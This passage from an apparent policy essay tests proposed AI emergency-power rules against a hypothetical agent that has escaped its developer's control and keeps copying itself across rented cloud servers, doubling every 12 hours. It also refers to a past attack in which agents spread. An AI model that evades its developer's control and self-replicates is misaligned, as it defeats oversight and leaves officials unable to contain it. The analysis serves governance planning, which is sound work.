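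Menon's other example, the Stafford Act, works less well than the essay suggests. Its definition of a major disaster lists events such as hurricanes and landslides, so it may not cover a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. The Act's looser definition of an emergency easily covers such an attack, and a law for AI should follow that definition. It could require an official to find that severe harm is likely, that someone outside the company has checked the evidence, that an emergency order would reduce the harm, and that no milder measure would be enough.

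Menon concedes that officials would lose some flexibility. Congress could limit the loss by attaching different triggers to different powers. An official could order companies to search their records on suspicion alone, because a mistaken search does little damage. An order to shut down a model that millions of people use should require much stronger findings and expire quickly.

### The escaped agents under Rasser's and Frazier's rules

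Suppose a cloud company finds ten copies of an AI agent running in rented accounts. A Californian developer built the agent but cannot stop it. The copies have not damaged anything, but their number doubles every 12 hours.

Under Rasser's rules, the cloud company calls the federal agency at hour 0, and the agency opens its emergency review. The order comes after the review, so if the agency uses its full 72 hours, there are 640 copies by the time it acts. The review may also stall, because the earlier tests that Rasser expects the agency to rely on would show what the agent can do but not where its copies are. If the developer had only used the model internally, there might be no earlier tests. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, no one connected it to OpenAI for four days.

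At hour 72 the agency issues its temporary order. Most of the remedies Rasser lists, such as repairs, narrower access and better logging, require the developer to control the model. This developer has lost control, so the agency needs the owners of the servers to disconnect them. Congress would have to expressly give the agency the power to order that.

The written determination is due 30 days later, on day 33. The outside review that counted the agents in the Hugging Face attack came out 41 days after the disclosure. The agency could publish a determination without a full count, but if its validators required a full count, the order would lapse while copies were still running.

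Frazier's rules allow a governor to act in the first hours, when there might still be only ten or twenty copies. But the governor first needs objective findings. A warning from the developer alone would not be enough, so the state would need an independent technical body that could examine the servers that day. Frazier's example of a suitable trigger is an AI-caused disruption of the power grid, and here nothing has been disrupted. Getting the findings could easily take the first day or two, and by then ten copies would have become 160.

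Once the governor had a finding, he or she could use only the tools on the legislature's list. The list might include an order to disconnect a server. Seizing the server to preserve evidence would probably count as commandeering property, which Frazier wants to exclude. The order would also have no force outside the state, so copies in Virginia or Germany would keep multiplying.

The legislature has to vote on day 14, and the governor might have to recall it because it may not be in session. Legislators would hear that two weeks of searching had found some copies, nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how many copies were left. They might reasonably let the declaration lapse, and the governor would then have no emergency power over copies found on day 15.

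The two bills in Congress would not fill these gaps. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on the first day if the agents posed a large enough risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order even if there had been no damage. But orders under both bills would go to the company that develops or operates the model, and in this case officials would need to give orders to the companies that own the servers.
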